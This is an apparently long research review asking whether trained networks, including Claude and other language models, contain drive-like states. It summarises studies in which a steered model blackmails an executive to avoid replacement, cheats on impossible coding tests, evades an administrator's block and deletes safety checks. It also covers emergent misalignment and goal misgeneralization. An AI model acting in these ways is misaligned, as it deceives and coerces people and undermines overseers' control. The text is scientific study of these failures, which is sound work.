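In Boix-Adsera's construction, a few independent signals occupy part of a much wider stream. The three identical thirst nodes are a smaller example, because all three are active but the layer's activity varies along only one direction. A transformer could similarly hold a drive as an activation direction in a stream thousands of numbers wide, and counting the nodes in each layer would not reveal it.

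A language model has to keep track of names, grammar, code and much else, so its overall task has a high rank, and we shouldn't expect the whole stream to be narrow. The relevant low rank is that of a smaller table, such as one that records how different obstacles change an agent's tendency to retry, search or ask. Researchers could measure that table and then look for a direction in the stream that accounts for it.

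### Why a waist is not yet a motive

Friedlander and colleagues count alphabets and the optic nerve as bow-ties. English speakers can write any word with 26 letters, and the human optic nerve carries signals from about 100 million light-sensitive cells along about a million fibres. Neither is a motive, because both compress information that people can use for any purpose.

The networks that Friedlander and colleagues evolved also lack most of the properties that make a state a drive. Signals pass through them once, so activity at the waist ends when the input does. They have no input that indicates success, so success can't reduce that activity. Blocking one output doesn't strengthen another, so they can't switch to a different means. They can therefore pass the tests for fan-in, fan-out and mediation while failing the other three.

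A waist can include satiation without getting wider. Suppose the thirst table has a fourth cue, water reaching the stomach, which removes three units of thirst. Its column is (−12, −30, −6), another multiple of (4, 10, 2), so the rank is still one. If the water had to stop the rat drinking but not pressing the lever, the rank would rise to two. This suggests that training is more likely to make a shared state act like a drive if the agent can tell when it has succeeded and gets more reward by stopping all the related behaviour. If every training episode ends as soon as the tests pass, a coding agent can't learn to stop.

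Even when the tasks reward stopping, training may settle on a simpler solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe how such a solution can win even if it fits the data slightly less well. In Bayesian inference, which weighs possible solutions by how well they explain the data, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

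*n* × loss + *λ* log *n*

where *n* is the number of examples, the loss is the average error and *λ* measures complexity. Suppose a simple solution drives a coding agent past every obstacle, while a more complex one makes an exception when the agent lacks permission. If the simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher and a complexity 20 lower, it wins with 10,000 examples, because its extra error costs 100 and its simplicity saves about 184. With 100,000 examples, the extra error costs 1,000 and the simplicity saves only about 230, so the solution with the exception wins. Whether gradient descent makes the same trade-off is a hypothesis, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use to explain how training could favour a simple but misaligned solution for a time.

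## Whether trained models contain states that work like drives

A network can have a narrow shared layer without having any motives, so evidence for drives has to come from what particular states do inside particular models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for states corresponding to 171 emotions and concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it sometimes acts as a person with an emotion would, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help cause this. They don't claim that the model feels anything. They weren't looking for drives, so we have to apply the six tests to their results ourselves.

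### Finding a direction for each emotion

The researchers had Claude write short stories about characters feeling each emotion. It wrote twelve stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. Claude was told not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms, so a story had to convey desperation, for example, through what the character did, said and thought. The researchers then recorded the model's internal values as it processed the stories, mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They averaged these values over all the stories for one emotion, leaving out the start of each story, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral conversations. This left one activation direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

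The vectors responded to situations that never named an emotion, so they weren't just detecting emotional words. A message from someone who had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice raised the "desperate" vector. One from someone with a dying phone and a burglar at the door raised the "afraid" vector. In another test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the user was cheerful in both versions.

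The vectors also form a map much like the ones psychologists draw of human emotions. Its main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings. This is weak evidence for drives, because a model can evidently learn which emotions resemble each other from the way people use words, whether or not it has any motives. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had never been trained as an assistant and found a correlation of 0.72. Much of the map was already present in the fixed lists of numbers that stand for individual words before the model uses any context, where the correlation was 0.48.

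### Choosing between activities

To find out whether the vectors affect what the model prefers, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities and asked it to choose between pairs of them. They used its choices to calculate Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

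An activity's score correlated with how strongly its description activated particular emotions, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The researchers then steered the model with one emotion vector at a time while it processed the descriptions of half the activities, with the other half as a control. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model chose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% of the time after losing 303. Across 35 vectors, those more strongly correlated with preference also tended to have larger steering effects (r = 0.85).

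These are stated preferences about activities that the model never carried out. The steering was also strong, at half the average size of the model's internal values, which is at least five times the strength used in the blackmail and cheating experiments. The result shows that emotion vectors can influence a choice, but the experiments that used weaker steering and measured actual behaviour are better evidence about motives.

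### Blackmail and impossible tests

In the blackmail experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an AI system handling email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used the early version because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone.

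| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

The second experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of 100,000 numbers within a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function, which is already very fast, took about five times that long. But the numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sum at once. The model could therefore cheat by checking a few entries, assuming the rest followed the pattern and applying the formula. This would give a wrong answer for a list that started out evenly spaced and then changed.

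Without steering, the model cheated on this task 30% of the time. It always cheated when steered towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, and never when steered away from it at the same strength. Across all seven tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with the strongest steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it. Cheating fell from about 65% to 10% as the researchers increased "calm".

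### "Desperate" on the six tests

Of the states in the study, "desperate" is the closest to a drive. Its fan-in is fairly wide, as its reading rose in situations that have little wording in common. It rose when a program failed its tests, when Alex learned that new restrictions would begin in less than two hours, and when a coding agent noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its budget with work still to do. But the researchers found many of their examples by ranking transcripts from over 6,000 test scenarios and looking at the 50 with the highest readings for each vector. This method shows that such cues can raise the state, but not how reliably they do.

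The fan-out is also wide. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust points out that the same pattern accompanied working more efficiently when the budget was short, cheating when the tests were impossible, and blackmail when somebody threatened Alex. The steering experiments cover only cheating and blackmail, so the link to efficiency is a correlation from one session. A drive's responses should also serve a common end, as the responses to hunger serve to get food. The only end these three actions share is something like getting out of trouble, and the kind of trouble differs each time. In this respect "desperate" is more like the alarm that makes a mouse hide or run than like hunger.

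Steering provides good evidence that raising the state produces the behaviour. The evidence that cues act through the state is weaker, because subtracting a fixed amount can do more than remove the state. Suppose a threat raises the reading from 0 to 3 and the researchers subtract 5. At −2, the model may be so far from desperate that it wouldn't blackmail anyone, even if the threat normally caused blackmail in some other way. Setting the reading to zero in every run would be a fairer test. If the threat still increased blackmail, it would have to be acting through something other than the state.

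One transcript offers suggestive evidence of satiation. "Desperate" rose as the model's attempts at the list task failed, fell when the cheating solution passed the tests, partly returned while the model checked the solution, and fell again as it finished. If this is a drive, passing the tests satisfies it even without a general solution, since the program met the time limit only by exploiting the pattern in the test lists. But the error messages stopped when the tests passed, so a state that simply tracked the latest message would also have fallen then.

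The impossible tasks also come close to testing whether the model switches to another method when its usual one is blocked, because it usually passed by programming honestly and the time limit ruled that out. Steering towards "desperate" made the model much more likely to cheat instead. But it had probably seen programmers exploit evenly spaced numbers before, so it may have just been trying familiar tricks one after another. Nobody blocked the cheat as well to see what the model would try next.

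The "desperate" vector is least like a drive in its persistence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. They looked for one by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages with the highest readings had little to do with emotion, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

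Some effects of context last for a sentence or two. When a user said that a marriage had been going badly rather than well, the "happy" reading in the later layers was lower during an identical description of an anniversary party. A language model can also draw on earlier text, so it might behave consistently by recomputing the same emotion at each step. That would be enough for many practical purposes, but the state would disappear if the text that caused it were removed.

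### Anger, sadness and nerves

Other vectors had effects that are hard to explain as drives. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the model wasn't simply acting to escape an unpleasant state, and the waist for this behaviour can't be a single scale from bad to good. "Desperate" could still work like a drive, since two unpleasant states can have opposite effects on behaviour, as hunger and nausea do on eating.

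Steering toward anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and reduced it beyond that. At 0.1, Alex was so angry that it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage over Kyle. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. If anger were a drive to avoid being replaced, more anger should have made Alex's attempts to avoid it more effective, or at least more frequent. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently because Alex lost its moral hesitation and became confident that the threat was justified.

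This is roughly how a novelist would write a furious or overconfident employee, so it fits the idea that the model is playing a character. The outbursts would be less expected from drives alone. But an animal's drives can also interfere with its planning, so anger that spoils a plan isn't decisive evidence by itself.

### Whose desperation it is

In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" reading jumped when Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair private. The desperation was Kyle's, and nothing had yet happened to Alex. Sofroniew and colleagues found more generally that the model has one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party. It uses the same two sets for users, the assistant and characters in stories.

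Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that an agent can represent an emotion concept without having the emotion. Zare also thinks steering doesn't settle the matter, because a model that predicts text uses its concepts to decide what comes next, so changing them will change what it writes. Better evidence would be a state that tracks what has happened to the system itself and can't be fully explained by the emotional content of its training text.

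In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) asks whether language models have states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure, and reaches a similar view. Williams thinks the emotion vectors may be closer to beliefs about what various characters, including the assistant, feel. But the assistant's own emotions could still have a special role even if the same direction represents an emotion in the assistant and in other characters, since human brains probably also use some of the same machinery for their own feelings and other people's. The difference could lie in how the rest of the network uses the information.

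The cheating experiment is the best evidence against the claim that these states are only concepts. When the researchers steered the model towards "desperate" on the list task, it cheated more, but its reasoning showed no obvious sign of desperation. Steering a mere concept should have changed what the model talked about. The experiment still doesn't show that the state belongs to the model rather than to a character, because a desperate programmer in a story might also cheat and keep quiet about being desperate.

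An experiment could separate the two by giving the model a log of another agent failing the same tests, then a task of its own that it can solve honestly or with an easy cheat. If the log raises the "desperate" reading and makes the model cheat more, then other agents' troubles drive its behaviour as much as its own do. If the log raises the reading but only the model's own failures lead to cheating, the network must represent some troubles as the assistant's own.

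### Whether averaging creates a shared state

Averaging the model's activity over 1,200 stories about desperation produces one vector whether or not the model has a single desperation state. Suppose failed tests, threats of replacement and eviction notices activate three mutually orthogonal directions. The average of the three would have a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each. A probe based on that average would give a higher reading for all three cues, and steering along it would push the model along all three directions at once, so both results would look like evidence of a shared state.

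This can't be the whole explanation for "desperate", because the vector was built from stories whose topics didn't involve programming, such as an eviction, a rejected manuscript and two colleagues stuck in an elevator. If the model had a separate habit for failed tests, there is no obvious reason why a vector built from those stories would contain it. Yet the vector's activation rose with failed tests, and steering with it increased cheating, so at least part of the state must be common to fiction and coding. Different vectors also had opposite effects, which makes it unlikely that any large enough push would have led to cheating.

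It is still uncertain how much the three cues share, and removing the direction would help to measure that. If all three used one direction, removing it would eliminate the signal from each. In a hypothetical case with three unrelated directions, removing their average would leave two-thirds of each signal along its own direction, and much of the behaviour might survive. Researchers should also reword the tasks many times because, as Zare points out, nobody has systematically checked that emotion readings stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

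*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows why removal matters. It looked for a direction that tracks how much a model prefers one task to another. According to Williams, steering along this direction could make Google's Gemma 3 choose tasks it would otherwise have turned down, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged. Gemma seems to have other ways of making those choices, so the direction is a weak candidate for a waist. The same steering had no effect on a larger Qwen model from Alibaba.

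### Attention and motivation

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that emotions do more than influence what a person says or chooses. Fear narrows a person's attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's emotion vectors affect its output in the same way as any other feature of the context, without reorganizing how it processes information. Each step of a language model's computation also has a fixed structure, so an emotion can't send some information down a faster path.

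This fairly describes what Sofroniew and colleagues left out, but they didn't measure attention, so its absence is an assumption. A transformer recalculates at each step how much weight to give each earlier word, and a change in its internal values could shift those weights. Researchers could steer towards "desperate" while Alex works through the inbox and see whether Alex draws more on the emails about the affair and less on the rest. They could also count the words of reasoning Alex produces before acting, because a model can't speed up a single step but can decide after fewer steps.

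The claim about motivation is harder to accept as it stands. Steering towards "desperate" alone raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. (Goldenberg and Gross attribute this figure to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together.) A change that large in how an agent treats another person looks like a change in motivation, at least in the sense that matters for predicting behaviour. We lack evidence that the change lasts after the steering stops.

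Goldenberg and Gross are also suspicious of how consistent the vectors are. In brain imaging studies, the same emotion produces different patterns across people and occasions, so a fixed direction for fear looks to them more like the meaning of a word than the emotion itself. This objection is weaker against drives. Brain scans blur together the activity of many thousands of cells, and recordings from individual cells in the mouse hypothalamus found a consistent slow state for aggression. A shared drive should also look roughly the same on each occasion, because it has to link many cues to many actions.

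### A reading of how well things are going

The narrowest shared state in a language model may not correspond to any named emotion. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained language models on a maze made of emojis that had no obvious good or bad associations. One emoji earned a reward, another brought a penalty, and each ordinary step slightly lowered the total reward. As Williams describes the results, the internal patterns for reward and penalty came to point in nearly opposite directions, and the axis between them also tracked whether the model was succeeding at unrelated work such as maths problems.

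Steering towards the penalty end made the models doubt their answers, refuse more requests and get stuck correcting themselves. It had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so reinforcement learning had attached the maze to an existing axis instead of building a new one. The emotion study supports this, because the vectors responded in broadly similar ways before and after Claude's training as an assistant. If later training mostly reuses what models learned from text, varied tasks may connect new cues to existing states more often than they create new drives.

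*The Value Axis* (2026) found something similar in a smaller Qwen model, where one direction tracked how likely the model's current approach was to succeed. This direction distinguished confident from hesitant answers and correct from corrupted code. Steering the model towards the high end made it less likely to correct itself.

An axis of this kind has wide fan-in, since almost any setback should lower it, and some fan-out, since it affects confidence, self-correction and refusals. But an estimate of success isn't a motive. Williams gives the example of a cool-headed chess player who follows how the game is going without feeling much about it. Researchers could tell an estimate from a drive by changing the stakes while keeping the chance of success the same. For example, a user might lose nothing if the program fails in one version of a task, but lose a year's work in the other. An estimate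 of success should be the same in both versions, whereas a drive to finish the task would probably be stronger in the second.

Williams also describes an experiment in which Ren and colleagues told models that they could end a conversation at any point by calling a function. The models tended to call it more in the kinds of conversation that they reported made them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. This resembles an animal leaving an unpleasant place. But training about which requests are inappropriate might also explain it, by leading models both to call a conversation unpleasant and to end it. Steering the internal state while keeping the conversation the same would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers didn't try that.

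### Agents trained in mazes and puzzles

Any drives in a network trained only by reinforcement can't come from human writing, because its training includes none. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Alex Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in pictures of mazes. They identified eleven channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. Changing the numbers elsewhere on the grid could draw the agent there, although less reliably than moving the cheese itself.

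This was early evidence that researchers could find part of a goal inside a trained network and redirect it. It partially passes the mediation test and does not pass the others. The cue was always a picture of cheese and the response was always movement, so there was little variety in the cues that could converge on a state or in the responses that state could affect. The game also ended when the agent reached the cheese, so training gave the network no reason to learn to stop seeking cheese after getting it.

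Later work found plans as well as goals. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They could read from the network's internal values which way it would push each box several moves ahead, and they could make it carry out a different plan by changing those values. An agent that plans can switch between means without having a drive for each one, so this result fits the account with one goal and many means at least as well as the account with shared drives.

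Agents with simulated bodily needs are the most natural place to look for satiation. Designers can give a robot or a simulated animal a battery or food store that runs down, and reward it for keeping the level within limits. Zare treats robots built around such needs as having states grounded in their own condition, which language models generally lack, but notes that researchers in this area have mostly studied how to produce adaptive behaviour. If the designers write the need into the agent, its satiation is little evidence of what training creates. It would be more useful to test whether the network learns a single internal signal of need that changes its response to every source of energy, including sources it has never used while its energy was low. The salt experiment tested this in rats, and the same design should work for a simulated animal.

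### A language model and a useless key

Language model agents combine goals given in a prompt with what the model learned earlier. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time.

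The researchers then removed the door but left the key, so the key no longer had a use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. If it had pursued keys only to open doors, it should have stopped once there was no door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent was following an association from its training text, where picking up keys usually means progress in a game. That would make the pursuit more like a habit than a drive, but they didn't test whether the agent would look for the key by unfamiliar means or stop pursuing keys after collecting one.

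They also trained probes to reconstruct the agent's map of the maze from its internal values. On mazes 11 squares wide, a nonlinear probe identified 76% of squares correctly and a linear one only 39%, so a search limited to linear directions would have missed most of the map. Even in the largest mazes, the probe's estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. Of the moves that were wrong for the real maze, about 58% were right for the decoded map, so many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about where things were.

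The probes could read the map from single layers, but changing just one of those layers didn't affect the agent's choices. Copying in internal values from a maze with the agent or goal moved changed its choices only when done in all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the chosen move. Knowing a goal's location also isn't a motive, since an agent can know exactly where a square is without caring whether it gets there. A drive would have to show up in how strongly the agent pursues the square, and the study didn't look for a state that tracks this.

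### Experiments nobody has reported

The most informative experiment would give a coding agent several kinds of trouble, such as impossible tests, a shrinking budget and a threat of replacement, and remove the "desperate" direction in half the runs. Researchers would also block the agent's usual response to each kind, for example by hiding the test lists so that the formula trick can't work. If the same drive produces all these responses, agents with the direction intact should look for new ways out of every kind of trouble, and agents without it should do so less in every case. If removing the direction changes behavior in only one kind of trouble, the responses to the others must have their own mechanisms.

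To test for satiation, researchers could have a colleague repair the program and tell the agent, while the old error messages stay on the screen. This would show whether "desperate" follows the problem or the messages. The researchers would have to confirm that the agent believes the colleague, perhaps by letting it run the program.

To test for persistence, Zare proposes pushing a state for some time, releasing it, and measuring how it recovers in a context that doesn't repeat the original cue. The comparison should include a second system that behaves the same way in ordinary tests but acquired the behaviour differently, for instance through a prompt. A return to normal means little on its own, because almost any system drifts back once the pushing stops. With a language model, the experimenter would also have to delete whatever the model wrote while steered, because reading its own frantic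 text could make it "desperate" again.

Zare also suggests comparing a budget that actually runs out with one that the prompt only describes. For example, an agent that loses access to its tools after 50 calls can't get around the limit, whatever it writes. If a real shortage reorganizes the agent's planning in ways that a described one doesn't, the state responsible depends on more than the prompt's description.

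Williams proposes a "painkiller test", in which a model can press one of three buttons without knowing what they do. One button pushes its internal state towards the pleasant end of an axis, another towards the unpleasant end, and the third does nothing. If models learn to press the first button, and press it more when experimenters start them in an unpleasant state, the state itself motivates them. Hungry rats passed a rough version of this test when they learned a maze to get food delivered straight to the stomach, but they also pressed a lever for brain stimulation that made them eat. A model could likewise seek out a state that increases its pursuit of something, so a button press would show that the state is rewarding but not what it is a drive for.

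## How shared states carry goals into new situations

Suppose a coding agent has learned to handle five obstacles: a missing file, an expired password, a crash, a slow server and a full disk. Each one activates the same internal state, roughly "something is blocking the task". That state makes five actions more likely: reading the error message, trying again, searching the documentation, looking for another route and asking the user. Training then rewards the agent for trying again after a sixth obstacle, a corrupted download. If the agent learns this by linking corrupted downloads to the existing state, it also gains the other four responses, although training never rewarded them after a corrupted download. An agent with a separate link for every pair of obstacle and action would learn only to try again, and would need separate training for each of the other four.

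A small calculation shows how much training one response changes others. Let *a* be the strength of the link from corrupted downloads to the drive, and *b* the strength of the link from the drive to trying again, so the strength of the response is *ab*. All the old links have a strength of 1, *a* starts at 0, and training continues until *ab* = 1. Gradient descent changes each link at a speed proportional to the strength of the other, which keeps *b*<sup>2</sup> − *a*<sup>2</sup> at its starting value of 1. Training therefore ends with *a* ≈ 0.79 and *b* ≈ 1.27. This also changes nine other responses. Corrupted downloads now produce the four unrewarded actions at 79% of their usual strength, and the five old obstacles make the agent try again 27% more strongly than before.

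Real networks may have both kinds of link. If a direct link from corrupted downloads to trying again also starts at zero, part of the learning goes into that link, and the unrewarded actions reach only about 48% of their usual strength.

A mistake spreads in the same way. Suppose the sixth obstacle is a notice that an administrator has deliberately closed a folder, and training rewards the agent for reading the notice, which is the right response. If the notice now raises the "blocked" state, the agent will also look for another route into the folder, which is what the administrator wanted to prevent. The agent with separate links would just read the notice.

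### Wrong cues, proxies and new means

Even a drive for the right thing can produce bad behaviour in a new situation. When someone picks up a wax apple to eat, their hunger is ordinary, but the wrong cue has triggered it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report what may be a similar case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If its designers wanted it to find lines, the agent was following the wrong cue, colour instead of shape.

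The agent might instead have wanted yellow things, in which case its drive tracked a proxy. Satiation would help distinguish these two explanations. A hungry person puts a wax apple down after one bite and keeps looking for food, whereas someone who collects wax fruit is satisfied. An agent that sought lines should likewise leave the gem after reaching it and noticing the mistake.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a clearer case of a proxy. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the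 screen, as if they were more keys to collect, when they only showed the keys it already had.

A drive can also become harmful because the agent learns new ways to satisfy it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a test in which a model works on an objective such as making software more efficient, and can do better by removing safety checks. The drive for efficiency is harmless in itself, and a weak agent might never notice that the checks take time. A stronger agent with the same drive would notice and might delete them. Developers who tested the weak agent on every possible cue would still miss this, because the cue and the drive are unchanged and only the fan-out has grown.

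### The coin at the end of every level

A well-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved it to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

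An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident in many levels. The 2023 follow-up *CoinRun* measured how often this happens, and its standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be due entirely to skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. One part of their agent chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, with or without a coin there. Yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. If it had been trying to reach the place where the coin used to be, it should have stopped or turned back. The two parts had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

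A habit of heading right, combined with skill at dodging, best explains this behavior. We don't need to posit a drive, because moving right serves the goal in every level and nothing the agent reaches makes it stop. But every training level ended at the coin, so we can learn little about satiation from this result.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The agents learned about coins in general from coins in a few unusual places, as we would expect if all coins activate some shared representation. But that representation could be a concept of a coin with a single habit attached.

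### Searching for the levels where a proxy fails

A small number of unusual levels helps only if training gives them enough weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when training does so. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly by the true goal. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, a level with the cheese somewhere else is typically distinguishing.

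Ordinary training maximizes average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share *α* of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most *α* on average. Training never reaches the exact maximum, so suppose it stops once the agent is within *ε* of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that whenever *α* ≤ *ε*, some agent that pursues the proxy meets this standard. If a share *β* of levels are distinguishing after training, and pursuing the proxy can reduce reward by more than *C* in each, that agent's average reward can be more than *βC* below the maximum. With *β* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, for example, an agent that lost at most 0.01 in training could lose more than 0.45 afterwards.

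Their alternative is to train for minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to do well on those. If the agent can see the whole level, some strategy is perfect in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within *ε* of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most *ε* in every level, and the same bound holds for any mixture of levels, however common the distinguishing levels later become.

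The proof assumes that the adversary can find or create distinguishing levels and that the reward in them is correct. It covers only levels the adversary can choose. If a coding agent's training tasks include no administrators' notices, the guarantee doesn't apply to situations with such notices.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small worlds: one with cheese in the corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in the corner and keys worlds, but only 1% in the dish world. Regret-based methods did better in most cases. They all worked at 1% in the corner world, and the one with the most flexible adversary worked in all three worlds with only one distinguishing level in 100,000, if it was given the best possible reward for each level.

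A practical adversary has to estimate that best reward from the agent's own past attempts, and this failed in the keys-and-chests environment. The agent rarely did well by luck in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. Ordinary training outperformed training with the more flexible adversary in this environment.

Neither theorem depends on what is inside the agent, so both hold equally for drives and habits. The maps of where trained mice could find cheese are more informative about which of the two the mice had. As distinguishing levels became more common or the adversary improved, the mice found cheese in more and more positions. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they let the cheese vary within a growing region near the corner. Their agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent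 with one state for "cheese" that controlled all its movements should have switched more sharply from finding cheese nowhere to finding it everywhere. Gradual spread fits a set of position-dependent habits better, although a drive that competes with an old habit could also produce it.

### Two goals in sequence

Developers train most advanced AI systems in several stages, so an agent may carry old goals into new training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this with 298 agents in mazes where the goal was an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal and others on two goals in sequence, with three million steps in each stage. Some mazes contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

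Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. The 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals, made 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 trials with each pair. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of preferring one object to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Training hadn't required this consistency, because it never made the agents choose between two rewarded objects.

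Agents kept their early goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

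Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until they sum to a target. In a simplified version with a target of 2 and equal learning for all features, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it next adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, cross ends at 0.5 and diamond stays at 1. The red cross is now worth 2, but the red diamond is worth 2.5, so the agent prefers its old goal to its latest one.

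In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared across all the agents, and predicted the agents' favourites with 87.7% accuracy. A version given only the last goal reached 77.3%, and a version given both goals but not their order reached 87.1%. The most useful information was therefore which features an agent had ever trained on, and the order added little overall.

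These agents didn't replace each goal with the next, or the version of the model with no memory would have predicted their choices better. They also can't have learned characters from human writing, since they had no human writing to learn from. Several attractions to particular features, added together, fit the results well, which is close to shard theory's account of motives. We could call each attraction a drive with a narrow range, because an unfamiliar object with a familiar shape can trigger it. But the only response is to walk towards the object, so the experiment can't show fan-out. The model also describes the agents' choices, not the network's internal values. Each agent had only one random starting point, and all of them used the same kind of network, so other networks may favour other features.

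### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Language models have sometimes generalized much further. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuned models might praise dictators or recommend crimes. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

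A collection of narrow habits can't easily explain this. Fine-tuning rewarded insecure code, so a habit should have produced more insecure code without changing the model's opinions on dictators. The security-course result also shows that the change depended on what the code seemed to reveal about its writer, as the character account predicts.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They then compared the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They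 called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active in text by morally questionable characters.

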